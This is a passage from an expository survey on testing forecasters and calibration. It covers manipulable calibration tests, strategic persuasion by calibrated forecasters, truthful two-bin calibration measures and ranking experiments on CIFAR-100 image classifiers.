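A tester might respond by demanding more than calibration. The difficulty is easiest to see with a weak test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes how to pass it. The forecaster announces 100% if there have been more rainy days than the forecasts implied, 0% if there have been fewer, and 50% if the two agree. Whatever the weather, the number of rainy days never differs from the sum of the forecasts by more than 0.5.

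A forecaster with no knowledge can still pass when the tester adds checks on particular kinds of days. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, considers checking rules that use past outcomes to select days, such as all days after a rainy one. The tester compares forecasts with outcomes on the selected days only. Lehrer proves that for any countable list of checking rules, a single forecasting scheme passes them all on every sequence of outcomes. The list can even contain every rule a computer could apply, although no computer could then run the forecasting scheme.

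If the only question is whether it will rain, Lehrer's method reduces to the trick for the weak test. The forecaster takes a weighted sum of the past errors of all the rules that apply today. She announces 100% if the sum indicates more rain than forecast and 0% if it indicates less, so today's miss can never make the sum worse. Someone who announces only 0% and 100% will usually fail an ordinary calibration test, but Lehrer's rules do not sort days by forecast, so they miss this. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) detect it by dividing the days that each rule selects into ranges of forecasts. They prove that a forecaster without knowledge can pass these tests too, though she may need to randomise again.

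### The general theorem

These results are cases of a more general one. Call a test manipulable if a forecaster with no knowledge of the process can be nearly sure to pass it, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a test is manipulable if it meets two conditions:

- It rarely fails a true expert, whatever the true process is.
- The tester decides whether to reject at any point using only the outcomes and predictions up to then.

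If a test fails a true expert at most 5% of the time, for instance, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as she likes. Longer records and more sophisticated statistics do not prevent this. One standard kind of test compares the probability of the observed record under the forecasts with its probability under a rival set, made by shifting each forecast by a fixed amount. An ignorant forecaster can pass this test as well.

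The reason is the same as in Hart's proof. In a game that the forecaster wins by passing the test, if the adversary has to reveal his strategy first, she knows the true process and can report it. The first condition, which protects true experts, then guarantees that she passes with high probability. By a minimax theorem, she therefore has a randomised strategy that does almost as well when she has to move first, knowing nothing about the process.

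These games can last for ever, so von Neumann's theorem for finite games is not enough. Olszewski and Sandroni use a more general minimax theorem and need the second condition to apply it. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, uses a different theorem about infinite games to cover testers who decide only after seeing the entire infinite record. His result applies to every "Borel" test of period-by-period forecasts, a very broad class that includes all the usual statistical tests. He also uses the axiom of choice to prove that some test outside this class is not manipulable.

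The theorem applies only to tests that all true experts reliably pass, so it is consistent with the earlier point that an ignorant forecaster cannot fake a low squared error. Suppose a tester passes only forecasters whose average squared error is below 0.2. An ignorant forecaster cannot guarantee a pass, but a true expert predicting fair coin tosses would fail, because her squared error is 0.25.

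The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the probability that the tester will choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can manipulate every test that meets the two conditions. The strategy may also be very hard to compute, as it is for a test designed by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra. Other researchers have studied testers who compare several experts, for example through cross-calibration, which groups the rounds by the combination of forecasts the experts gave.

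### Demanding a whole theory in advance

A tester can avoid the second condition by asking for more than a daily forecast. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni require the forecaster to submit a complete theory before the first day, with a forecast for every day after every possible history. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg had already proved in 2006 that such a test can be nonmanipulable, but their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, which can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni's proof does not need that assumption.

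A simplified version of their test uses one reference sequence, in which it never rains. The tester finds the smallest number t for which the forecaster's theory gives a probability of at most 1% to the event "the first t days are dry, but it rains later". The tester rejects the theory if this event happens, so a true expert fails with a probability of at most 1%. If the theory is a 50% chance of rain every day, t is 7, because seven dry days have a probability of 1/128. If the theory is a 1% chance every day, t is 459.

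An ignorant forecaster can choose her theory at random, but each theory has a finite t, so some number N exceeds t for 99% of her draws. If the first N days are dry and it then rains, she fails with probability at least 99%, so no strategy is safe on every sequence. The tester needs the whole theory because t depends on its predictions for future days. The full test uses infinitely many reference sequences. A true expert passes it with probability 1. For any random strategy an ignorant forecaster uses, the sequences on which she is certain to fail form a large set in a topological sense.

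That does not make the ignorant forecaster likely to fail. In the simplified version, she risks failing only if the record opens with a long dry spell. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that she will probably be caught, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. For any finite list of possible processes, she can choose a strategy that will almost certainly pass if one of them generates the data.

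Many genuine experts could not take the test anyway, because it requires a complete theory upfront. A meteorologist who won't know Friday's chance of rain until Thursday cannot provide one. Letting her forecast a fixed number of days ahead does not help, because Olszewski and Sandroni's earlier theorem covers that case too.

### Limiting the admissible theories

A tester who already knows something about the process can relax the first condition, which protects experts on every conceivable process. But her tests remain manipulable if she knows only that the chance of rain always lies between 20% and 80%. Pomatto (2019) shows in *Testable Forecasts* that a nonmanipulable test that finishes in finite time exists if and only if some mixture of the admissible processes is almost perfectly distinguishable from each of them. The tester can then use that mixture as a benchmark, and pass a forecaster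 only if the observed record was more probable under the forecaster's theory than under the benchmark.

For example, suppose the tester knows that it rains independently each day with the same unknown chance. Her benchmark gives equal weight to every possible chance. Under this benchmark, every number of rainy days from 0 to 100 is equally likely over 100 days. A forecaster who names 70% passes if it rains on 61 to 79 of those days, which happens about 96% of the time if the true chance is 70%.

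But under the benchmark, any chance a forecaster names passes on at most 21 of the 101 equally likely counts. An ignorant forecaster therefore passes at most 21% of the time on average over the possible chances, no matter how she randomises. So for at least one true chance, she passes no more than 21% of the time, and this limit falls towards zero as the record grows.

Olszewski and Sandroni point out that the tester hardly needs an expert in a case this simple, because she can estimate the chance of rain from the record herself. Pomatto's result also covers less trivial classes. These include the class of Markov processes, in which tomorrow's chance depends only on today's weather, and the class of all mixing processes, in which today's weather is almost no help in predicting the distant future. But if a tester who restricts the theories has misjudged the process, she will reject some experts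 without testing their forecasts.

### Contracts that charlatans refuse

A client could instead try to deter charlatans by paying for forecasts and imposing a penalty for failing a test. Suppose the fee is worth 1 to the forecaster, the penalty costs her 10, and a true expert fails at most 5% of the time. The expert expects to gain at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and accepts. If the test is manipulable, a charlatan can pass with 94% probability whatever happens, so she expects to gain at least 0.4 and accepts too. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that changing the fee and the penalty does not solve this problem, because the charlatan accepts whenever every true expert does. A nonmanipulable test would deter a charlatan who judges a contract by its worst case, but perhaps not a more optimistic one.

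Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, redefine an expert as someone who can learn more after she accepts the contract, even if she starts out knowing no more than a charlatan. Under the contract, the client pays the forecaster a fee. The forecaster then names the outcome she considers least likely and pays a penalty if it happens.

Suppose a clinical trial has either a 25% or a 75% chance of success, and an expert can run a pilot study that identifies the right figure three times out of four. A forecaster who considers the two figures equally likely will name the wrong outcome half the time without the study and 3/8 of the time with it. Suppose the fee for forecasting is 37, the penalty for naming the wrong outcome is 80, and the study costs 4. The expert expects 37 − 30 − 4 = 3 and accepts, while a charlatan with the same beliefs, who cannot run the study, expects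 37 − 40 = −3 and refuses. Experts with other beliefs also accept, because they either run the study or are already confident enough to do without it.

A charlatan who believes, with or without good reason, that the trial has a 30% chance of success also expects to gain 37 − 24 = 13 and accepts the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and deter every charlatan, because a charlatan may hold any belief that an expert may hold.

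The contract also works only if the possible models exclude some chances of success. If the trial's chance of success could be 50%, an expert who was almost certain of that figure would learn almost nothing from a pilot study. Any terms harsh enough to deter a charlatan with the same belief would also deter her.

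## Steering decisions with forecasts that stay calibrated

Some forecasters want a good calibration record only because people would stop listening without one. For example, a financial analyst who earns commission on an asset gains when investors buy it, but they follow her forecasts only while her record looks reliable. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how much such a forecaster can gain. In their model, a reader checks her past forecasts against the outcomes before each round. If her calibration error per round is within a margin that shrinks towards zero as the record grows, he chooses the action that would be best for him if her new forecast were correct. Otherwise he ignores the forecast, and she incurs a penalty for that round.

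### Merging true probabilities

Suppose the true chance of an event is 20% on half of all days and 70% on the other half. The reader acts when the forecast is at least 50%, and the forecaster wants him to act as often as possible. If she tells the truth, he acts on half the days. Over 600 days, she can do better like this:

| Days | True chance | Truthful forecast | Steering forecast | Expected events |
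|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 210 |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 |

She announces 50% on 500 days, and the event happens on about 250 of them, so her forecasts are calibrated. The reader now acts on 83% of days instead of 50%. She cannot add more 20% days to the group, because each one is 30 points below the reader's threshold and each 70% day is only 20 points above it, so the 300 70% days can offset only 200 of the 20% days.

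This is pooling again, used to influence a decision instead of to lower a score. Jain and Perchet prove that, for stationary ergodic processes, calibration allows no other kind of steering in the long run. Roughly, these are processes whose statistics do not drift and in which every long record shows the same frequencies. The long-run distribution of calibrated forecasts must be a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of true probabilities. A forecaster makes such a contraction by merging portions of the days with different true probabilities and giving each merged group its average probability. The overall average stays the same, and the forecasts can only move closer together. Conversely, the forecaster can produce any such contraction that uses finitely many forecast values and remain calibrated.

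The forecaster cannot spread the probabilities further apart because she has to announce each forecast before she sees the outcome. She can choose which days get a 90% forecast, but she doesn't know on which days the event will happen. In the long run, the event's frequency on the days she chooses equals the average true probability on those days, which is never above 70% in this example. If she keeps announcing 90%, she will fail the calibration test. Calibration therefore stops her from claiming more certainty than she has, but she can still withhold information.

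### The reduction to a persuasion problem

Jain and Perchet use this result to reduce the long game to a one-round problem called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what she will announce in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, works out what each announcement implies, and acts. The persuasion value is the highest average payoff the sender can get.

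When there are only two true probabilities, you can find this value on a graph. In the example, the forecaster's payoff is 0 for forecasts below 50% and 1 for forecasts of 50% or more, and the event happens 45% of the time overall. Her best strategy is to mix forecasts of 20% and 50%, so you draw a straight line from a payoff of 0 at 20% to a payoff of 1 at 50%. At 45%, the line's height is 25/30, or about 83%, as found above.

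Jain and Perchet prove that an informed forecaster's maximum long-run payoff under the calibration test equals the persuasion value. She reaches it by following the one-round rule every day. In the example, she announces 50% on every 70% day and, with probability 2/3, on each 20% day.

She might try to beat this value by failing the test on purpose now and then. Forecasts she makes while the reader is ignoring her still count towards her record, so they could offset misleading ones she makes while he is listening. But the gain is at most proportional to how often she fails, and a large enough penalty outweighs it. The penalty has to exceed about 2.4 times a bound on her payoffs.

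In ordinary Bayesian persuasion, the receiver has to know the sender's rule and trust her to follow it. Here, he knows neither the forecaster's rule nor the process that generates the outcomes, and only checks whether her past forecasts were calibrated. This check replaces a binding commitment, which benefits the forecaster.

The best forecasts for a forecaster need not equal a reader's threshold. Jain and Perchet also consider a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state, when the true chance is always 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform longer, while precise ones improve its reputation. For some weights on these two aims, the platform does best by announcing only 15% and 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9. It would prefer to announce 0% and 100%, but those forecasts would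 not be calibrated.

### What the forecaster has to know

A forecaster with no knowledge can also pass the calibration test, as the previous section explained, but she has less power to steer the reader's decisions. Suppose each day's weather is the same as the day before with probability 80%, so the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The reader acts when the forecast is at least 60%. An informed forecaster can announce 60% on all the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and the reader will act on 75% of days. Jain and Perchet guarantee an ignorant forecaster only the payoff from announcing the overall frequency, 50%, every day, and the reader never acts on a 50% forecast.

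Many real forecasters have plenty of past data but don't know the exact probabilities. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that uses crop forecasts to get farmers to plant a more diverse mix. The paper requires only decision calibration, meaning that forecasts are right on average among the cases where they lead a reader to the same action. Its algorithm searches a finite class of prediction rules, and random mixtures of them, for one that is nearly as persuasive as the best decision-calibrated choice. The number of past cases it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules and does not depend on how many different contexts exist. With a single reader, the agency does about as well as it would if it knew the full distribution and used the same class of rules.

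### When the reader is harmed

In the example with 20% and 70% days, suppose the reader gains 1 if he acts and the event happens, and loses 1 if he acts and it does not. With truthful forecasts, he acts only on the 70% days and gains an average of 0.4 on each, or 0.20 per day overall. With the merged forecasts, he acts on 83% of days and gains nothing on average. Without any forecasts, he would face a 45% chance every day, so he would never act and would also gain nothing. The forecaster has therefore removed all the value of her information without making him worse off than if he had ignored her. Average squared error rises from 0.185 to 0.235 per day, and the whole increase is in the refinement part.

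Jain and Perchet prove the general version of this limit. A reader who takes calibrated forecasts at face value has no regret in the long run, which means that no single action would have served them better across all the days with a given forecast. Some readers lose nothing from merging, because knowing the true probabilities would not have changed what they did. Others lose even though the forecaster had no interest in them. For example, someone who acts only at 60% or more would have acted on the 70% days, but never acts when those days are merged into a forecast below 60%.

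In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya construct a test with a similar guarantee. The test always passes a true theory, and it passes a false one only if adopting that theory would not leave the decision-maker substantially worse off than keeping their initial theory. This protects decision-makers from bad advice, but it does not ensure that they learn everything the expert knows.

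### Readers who learn from their own regret

The reader could ignore the forecasts' literal meaning and treat them as labels. After each label, he takes whichever action would have worked best on past days with that label. Many standard learning algorithms, called mean-based, work roughly like this. Jain and Perchet show that the forecaster can always get at least the persuasion value from such a reader, and sometimes more. In their example, the chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half, and the reader has four actions.

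| Action | Forecaster's payoff, dry / rain | Reader's payoff, dry / rain | Best for the reader when the chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 2 | 8 / 0 | 0–25% |
| B | 0 / 4 | 7 / 3 | 25–50% |
| C | 4 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 50–75% |
| D | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 75–100% |

Under a calibration test, the forecaster can get at most 2 per day, and telling the truth already gives her 2. Against the learning reader, she does the following:

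1. For the first half of the game, she announces "low" on 20% days and "high" on 80% days. The reader learns to choose A after "low" and D after "high", and she gets 2 per day.
2. She then swaps the labels. The reader still chooses A after "low" until rain has followed more than 25% of all the "low" forecasts, which takes 1/11 of the second half.
3. He then switches to B. The true chance of rain on these days is 80%, so B gives her 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The same happens after "high", where he switches from D to C.

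Her average over the whole game is 28/11, or about 2.55. The reader averages 5.0 per day, but would have averaged 6.4 if he had known the true probabilities. He still has no regret, because rain followed each label half the time overall, and no fixed action would have earned more than 5.0.

A stricter regret test would expose the problem. Swap regret measures how much the reader could have gained by replacing one of his actions with another every time he took it. Here he would have gained 2.6 each time he chose B after "low" if he had chosen D instead. Lin and Chen (2024) study a related model, in which the reader has no private information, in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. They prove that if his average swap regret is small, the sender can exceed the persuasion value by at most an amount proportional to that regret. This holds even if she knows his algorithm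 and keeps changing her strategy.

### Allowing a small calibration error

A practical calibration test has to tolerate some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how a forecaster would exploit that tolerance. They cap her expected ECE per round and assume the reader trusts her as long as she stays within the cap. The table shows their solution for the 20% and 70% days when the reader has two actions and the same payoffs as before.

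| Forecasts | Event frequency after a 50% forecast | Days on which the reader acts | Reader's gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | – | 50% | 0.20 |
| Steering, budget 0 | 50% | 83% | 0 |
| Steering, budget 0.02 | 47.8% | 90% | −0.04 |
| Steering, budget 0.05 | 45% | 100% | −0.10 |

With any budget above zero, the reader in this example does worse than if he had ignored the forecasts. A budget of 0.05 is enough to make him act every day.

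Feng and Tang also show more generally that a forecaster whose payoff depends only on her forecast and the reader's response always has an optimal strategy with two cut-offs. Forecasts above the upper cut-off are either too high or calibrated, those below the lower cut-off are either too low or calibrated, and those in between are calibrated. They suggest that this may explain why neural networks are often overconfident at both extremes. This explanation treats a network's training loss as the forecaster's payoff, and they acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not fit every such loss.

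A larger budget can sometimes help the reader. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are about 10%, 85% and 100%, and the reader has a very profitable action that he takes only when he is certain. With no budget, the forecaster merges the 85% and 100% cases into a single forecast of 90%, so he is never certain. With a budget of 0.05, she can announce 90% for the 85% cases alone. She then does better by announcing the certain cases truthfully, and both gain. If the budget rises any further, she starts to announce 100% for some of the 85% cases, which is disastrous for him.

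### Putting a price on miscalibration

In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) let a forecaster miscalibrate by any amount, subject to a penalty. The forecaster is an online platform that wants a customer to buy. The penalty is λ times the expected distance between the platform's claims and the true frequencies behind them, and it represents damage to the platform's reputation. The customer cannot see the platform's algorithm, so he has to work out which claims it has an incentive to make.

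Suppose 25% of products suit the customer, and he is willing to buy a product if the chance that it suits him is at least 50%. If λ is zero, the platform will say whatever sells, so he never buys. If λ is positive, the platform can claim 50% for all the suitable products and a third of the unsuitable ones, and 0% for the rest. These claims are calibrated, but the platform is tempted to add more unsuitable products to the 50% group. Each one adds λ/2 to its penalty and might bring another sale, so the claims are credible only if the customer buys with probability at most λ/2 when he sees 50%. At λ = 1 he buys half the time, and from λ = 2 he buys every time.

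Guo and Shmaya prove that in all games of this type, the platform can get its best equilibrium payoff with just two claims, both calibrated, if the distance is a Wasserstein distance. The result fails for the Kullback–Leibler distance, which barely penalizes very small miscalibrations. Under that distance, the platform has to exaggerate to be believed. At λ = 1, it claims a chance of about 82% for products with a 50% chance of suiting the customer, who allows for the exaggeration and buys.

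Guo and Shmaya found what may be a real case of such exaggeration at Redfin, a property website that labels some houses "hot homes". The label means the seller has at least a 70% chance of accepting an offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 of these homes around Chicago in March 2018, and only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. However, an inaccurate algorithm could produce the same gap without any strategic intent.

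Harsher penalties do not make Guo and Shmaya's platform reveal more, because it can avoid them entirely by making claims that are true on average. In earlier economic models of lying, the sender can only name a state of the world and is penalised for naming the wrong one, so a large enough penalty forces her to reveal everything she knows. As λ rises, customers trust the platform more, and its payoff rises towards the persuasion value. In the example, once λ reaches 2, the platform sells half of its products, and half of those do not suit their buyers.

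## Exactly truthful calibration measures for a batch of forecasts

Under ECE, a forecaster gains by pooling because chance errors offset each other among events that share a forecast. Hartline and colleagues' averaged two-bin calibration error removes this gain when she makes all her forecasts before seeing any outcome. It was the first complete and sound calibration measure under which misreporting never lowers the expected error.

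### The averaged two-bin error

An analyst computes the measure as follows:

1. Choose a threshold q between 0 and 1. Put the forecasts below q in one bin and the rest in another.
2. In each bin, subtract the sum of the forecasts from the number of events, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of forecasts.
4. Average over all thresholds, with every value of q equally likely.

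As a formula, this is

two-bin error = average over q of (1/T²) × [ (Σ_{t: v_t < q} (y_t − v_t))² + (Σ_{t: v_t ≥ q} (y_t − v_t))² ]

Instead of drawing thresholds at random, the analyst can sort the forecasts and weight each split by the gap between the two neighbouring forecasts. This works because the bins change only when the threshold q passes a forecast.

Suppose a forecaster announces the true chances of two independent events, 40% and 60%. The threshold falls between them with probability 0.2, and otherwise both forecasts are in the same bin. If only the likelier event happens, the outcomes minus the forecasts are −0.4 and +0.4. These differences cancel in a shared bin, but in separate bins their squares add up to 0.32, so the two-bin error is 0.2 × 0.32 / 4 = 0.016. The table compares this forecaster with one who announces 50% for both events.

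| Outcomes | Chance | Announce 40%, 60% | Announce 50%, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0.24 | 0.226 | 0.25 |
| Both happen | 0.24 | 0.226 | 0.25 |
| Only the likelier one | 0.36 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Only the less likely one | 0.16 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Pooling never hurt under the smooth calibration error, but it now hurts when neither or both events happen. It still helps when exactly one happens, and the gains and losses balance exactly.

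### Why no misreport can lower the expected error

Hartline and colleagues prove that for any forecasts,

expected two-bin error = bias term + (1/T²) Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t)

The bias term is the two-bin error with the true probability p_t in place of each outcome y_t. It is never negative, and it is zero for truthful forecasts. The other term does not contain the forecasts, so no report can change it. The proof takes four steps:

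1. Fix a threshold. The total miss in a bin is Σ(y_t − v_t) = Σ(p_t − v_t) + Σ(y_t − p_t). The first sum is a bias that the forecaster chose, and the second is chance noise with an average of zero.
2. The expected square of the miss is the squared bias plus the variance of the noise. The cross term vanishes because the bias is a fixed number and the noise averages zero.
3. The outcomes are independent, so the variance of the noise is the sum of p_t(1 − p_t) over the events in the bin.
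4. Every event is in exactly one bin, so adding the two bins counts each event's variance once, wherever the threshold falls.

In the example, the variance term is (0.24 + 0.24)/4 = 0.12. A forecaster who announced 60% for both events would have a total bias of 0.2, which adds 0.2²/4 = 0.01 and brings her expected error to 0.13.

Step 3 is why the measure squares each bin's miss. If 100 fair coin tosses, each with a forecast of 50%, share a bin, the number of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average. If each toss has its own bin, the absolute misses add up to 50, so merging bins would improve the score on a measure based on absolute values. With squared misses, the expected total is 25 in both cases, because the shared bin has an expected squared miss of 25 and each of the 100 separate bins contributes 0.25.

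Squaring is not enough if the analyst also divides by the size of each bin, as the usual squared version of binned ECE does. The shared bin then contributes 25/100 = 0.25, while the separate bins still add up to 25, so merging them again lowers the expected error. Dividing by T² does not create this incentive, because T does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The next table gives expected errors for the 40% and 60% events under several measures.

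| Measure | Announce 40%, 60% | Announce 50%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE per event | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Two-bin error with absolute values | 0.288 | 0.24 |
| Two-bin error, squared but divided by bin size | 0.144 | 0.12 |
| Averaged two-bin error | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Squared error per event | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The proof works for any number of bins, and the analyst may choose the bins at random or based on the forecasts, for example by sorting the forecasts and cutting them into bins of equal size. Dividing by bin size is then harmless, because the forecaster can't affect the size. But the bins must not depend on the outcomes, as they do in the interval calibration error.

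### The need for independent events

The identity also fails if the outcomes are linked. Suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same weather, and the chance of rain is 50%. A truthful forecaster announces 50% for both, and her two-bin error is 0.25 whether it rains or not. If she instead announces 25% for one town and 75% for the other, the threshold falls between the two forecasts half the time, and her average error drops to about 0.20. Outcomes in nearby places are often linked, so the guarantee suits forecasts about unrelated medical scans better than regional weather forecasts.

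Independence also explains how a truthful calibration measure can exist. In the climate where it rains only on odd days, moving every forecast from 50% halfway towards the outcome, to 75% or 25%, raises the two-bin error from 0 to about 0.016. The standard theory of truthful scores would rule out this rise if any mixture of two beliefs were also a belief the forecaster might hold, but a mixture can break independence. Someone undecided between "every day is a coin toss" and "it rains on odd days only" believes that the days are linked, because one wet even day would refute the odd-day pattern. Forecasts of 75% and 25% for independent days express a different belief, so the theory's requirement does not apply to them.

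If the forecaster sees outcomes between forecasts, step 2 fails because she can choose a later bias to offset earlier noise, so the cross term no longer vanishes. Gokul and colleagues prove that no other complete and sound measure avoids this problem.

### Forecasts that tie with the truth

For a fixed batch of events, no forecasts have a better expected score than the true probabilities, but others can tie with them. The bias term is zero whenever each forecast equals the average true probability of the events that received it, so all forecasts that are calibrated in this sense tie with the truth. Pooling no longer improves the expected score, but a forecaster with an outside motive can still do it without worsening her score. The forecaster who steered her reader by merging 20% days with 70% days has the same expected two-bin error as a truthful forecaster.

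The ties disappear when the batch is a random sample and the forecaster must choose her forecasting rule before the sample is drawn. Hartline and colleagues prove that truthful forecasting is then the only rule that minimizes expected error. They also show that the expected two-bin error of any calibrated rule equals its expected squared error divided by T. If the 40% and 60% events are equally common in the population and the sample contains two events, the truthful rule has an expected error of 0.24/2 = 0.12, while the constant rule, which always forecasts 50%, has an expected error of 0.25/2 = 0.125. The constant rule does worse because some samples contain two events of the same kind, for which 50% is wrong on average.

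This changes the ranking of the three forecasters who faced 10,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The table multiplies the two-bin error by 10,000 to make it readable.

| Forecaster | ECE with 100 bins (total) | Two-bin error × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 230 | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 40 | 0.250 |
| Always 51% | 100 | 1.25 |

The miscalibrated forecaster now comes last by a wide margin. The truthful forecaster comes first, but her lead over the constant one is only 0.009, and chance differences between their scores in a single record are much larger. A longer record does not help, because the lead and the chance differences both shrink in proportion to 1/T. The measure therefore removes the reward for pooling but gives only a small reward for being informative, so an employer who wants informative forecasts still needs squared error.

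### Why two bins are enough

Completeness follows from the identity. Calibrated forecasts have no bias term on average, so their expected two-bin error is at most 1/(4T), which approaches zero as T grows.

Soundness is more surprising, because coarse bins usually let errors cancel. With a single bin, the measure would still be truthful, but it would check only whether the forecasts were right on average. The moving threshold stops errors in a shared bin from cancelling when it falls between their forecasts.

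Hartline and colleagues make this precise by comparing the measure with the smooth calibration error, which gives each forecast value a weight that may change only gradually. These weights are a combination of many small steps, each at one threshold. The misses on the two sides of a threshold limit how much its step can contribute, and because the weights change gradually, no narrow range of thresholds can contribute much. The smooth calibration error per round is therefore at most 1.5 times the absolute-value version of the two-bin error. The squared version is at least 2/9 of the square of the smooth calibration error, so it cannot vanish while the forecasts remain miscalibrated.

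The result also gives a test of calibration, which accepts the forecasts if their two-bin error is at most 1/T. Calibrated forecasts pass at least three quarters of the time, because their expected error is at most a quarter of that limit. If the average distance from calibration is above a certain constant times 1/√T, the forecasts fail at least three quarters of the time. No test can reliably detect deviations that are smaller by more than a constant factor. The test's running time grows in proportion to T, which no earlier calibration test had achieved.

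### Forecasts with more than two possible outcomes

An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, such as "cat", "dog" and "fox". Lu and colleagues prove the same identity for such forecasts. The analyst groups the forecasts into bins, adds up the misses for each label in each bin, and sums the squares of these totals. The expected result is a squared bias plus a variance that doesn't depend on the reported probabilities.

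Their experiments use a simpler version called classwise calibration, which treats each label as a separate yes/no question. Among images with a 30% forecast for "fox", 30% should show a fox. The analyst computes a squared binned error for each label and averages the results. This average is truthful because the error for each label is a truthful measure.

Many evaluations of classifiers check only the forecast for the top label, the one with the highest probability. A truthful yes/no measure is no longer truthful when applied to these forecasts, because the classifier can change which yes/no question is scored by changing its top label. Suppose there are ten labels, and for every image the true probabilities are 50% for "cat", 40% for "dog" and 10% for "fox". A truthful classifier predicts "cat" with 50% confidence, and its expected error over n images is 0.5 × 0.5 / n = 0.25/n. Another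 classifier gives all ten labels a probability of 10% and breaks the tie by choosing "fox". It is right 10% of the time, matching its confidence, and its expected error is only 0.1 × 0.9 / n = 0.09/n.

Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the fraction of wrong top labels, divided by n. The truthful classifier's expected error becomes (0.25 + 0.5)/n = 0.75/n, and the other's (0.09 + 0.9)/n = 0.99/n. In general, a classifier whose top label is right with probability q, and whose confidence is also q, has an expected error of (1 − q²)/n, so it does best by naming the most likely label. The correction is at most 1/n, so it disappears in large samples and the measure remains complete and sound.

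### Ranking forecasters by how informative they are

Truthfulness also affects how a measure ranks forecasters who aren't trying to game it. One forecast Blackwell-dominates another if someone who sees only the first could produce the second, possibly using random draws but no further information about the outcome. David Blackwell showed in 1951 that this holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their options and payoffs, can do at least as well with the first forecast as with the second. Forecasts of 40% and 60% dominate a constant 50%, because anyone can replace both numbers with 50%. In many pairs, neither forecast dominates the other, for example when two forecasters have noticed different patterns.

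Lu and colleagues prove that if one calibrated forecast dominates another, a truthful measure never gives the dominant one a higher expected error on a random sample. Because the dominant forecast is calibrated, its numbers are the true probabilities for someone who knows only that forecast. The other forecast's numbers are another report this person could have made, so a truthful measure can't give them a lower expected error. ECE violates this order in the 40% and 60% example, where it gives the dominant forecast twice the error of the other.

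The squared binned errors preserve the order under a small amount of miscalibration. The order holds if the better forecaster's lead in squared error, after correcting both forecasts for miscalibration, is at least n times her bias term. The factor n makes this condition hard to meet in large samples, where a fixed bias outweighs any difference in how informative the forecasts are.

### The experiment with image classifiers

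Lu and colleagues tested how stable these rankings are on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. They trained one small network, MobileNetV3-Small-1.0, 40 times, on between 2.5% and 100% of the 50,000 training images. They treated each version saved during these runs as a separate forecaster. They then adjusted each version by temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme. They chose that number on 5,000 validation images and computed all the errors on another 5,000.

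For each measure, they ranked the versions once by calibration error and once by the share of wrong top labels. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. The last column compares each measure's ranking with 2,000 bins to its ranking with 5 bins.

| Calibration measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins | 2,000 against 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
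| Ordinary top-label error | 0.972 | −0.009 | −0.277 | −0.285 |
| Squared top-label error, uncorrected | 0.966 | 0.045 | −0.121 | −0.115 |
| Squared top-label error, corrected | 0.998 | 0.691 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| Squared classwise error | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.895 |

The ordinary error shows the reversal described earlier, while the truthful classwise error gives nearly the same ranking with 5 bins as with 2,000. The corrected top-label error is also truthful, but its rankings with 5 and 2,000 bins have a correlation of only 0.272, so truthfulness alone does not make a ranking stable.

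The number of bins changes how much a bias counts. Suppose a classifier's confidence is one percentage point too high on all 5,000 images. With 5 equal bins, each bin has 1,000 images and a total bias of 10, which adds 5 × 10² / 5,000² = 0.00002 to the squared error. With 2,000 bins, the same bias adds 400 times less. The rest of the corrected error is then almost entirely the average of (1 − q²)/n over the images, which depends on how often the top label is right. The corrected measure therefore agrees with accuracy partly because it includes the share of wrong labels as a term. Similarly, the classwise error of a calibrated classifier is its squared error divided by a constant. These measures give steadier rankings partly because they mostly measure predictive quality when classifiers are already close to calibrated.

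The reversal also depended on which classifiers the researchers compared. In a second comparison, they trained nine architectures five times each. The correlation between rankings with 2,000 and 5 bins was then 0.624 for the ordinary error and 0.907 for the classwise error, so changing the number of bins made the ordinary ranking less reliable but did not reverse it. Lu and colleagues warn that their ranking guarantees may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which can leave a model's stated probabilities poorly calibrated.

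## Approximately truthful measures when outcomes arrive one by one

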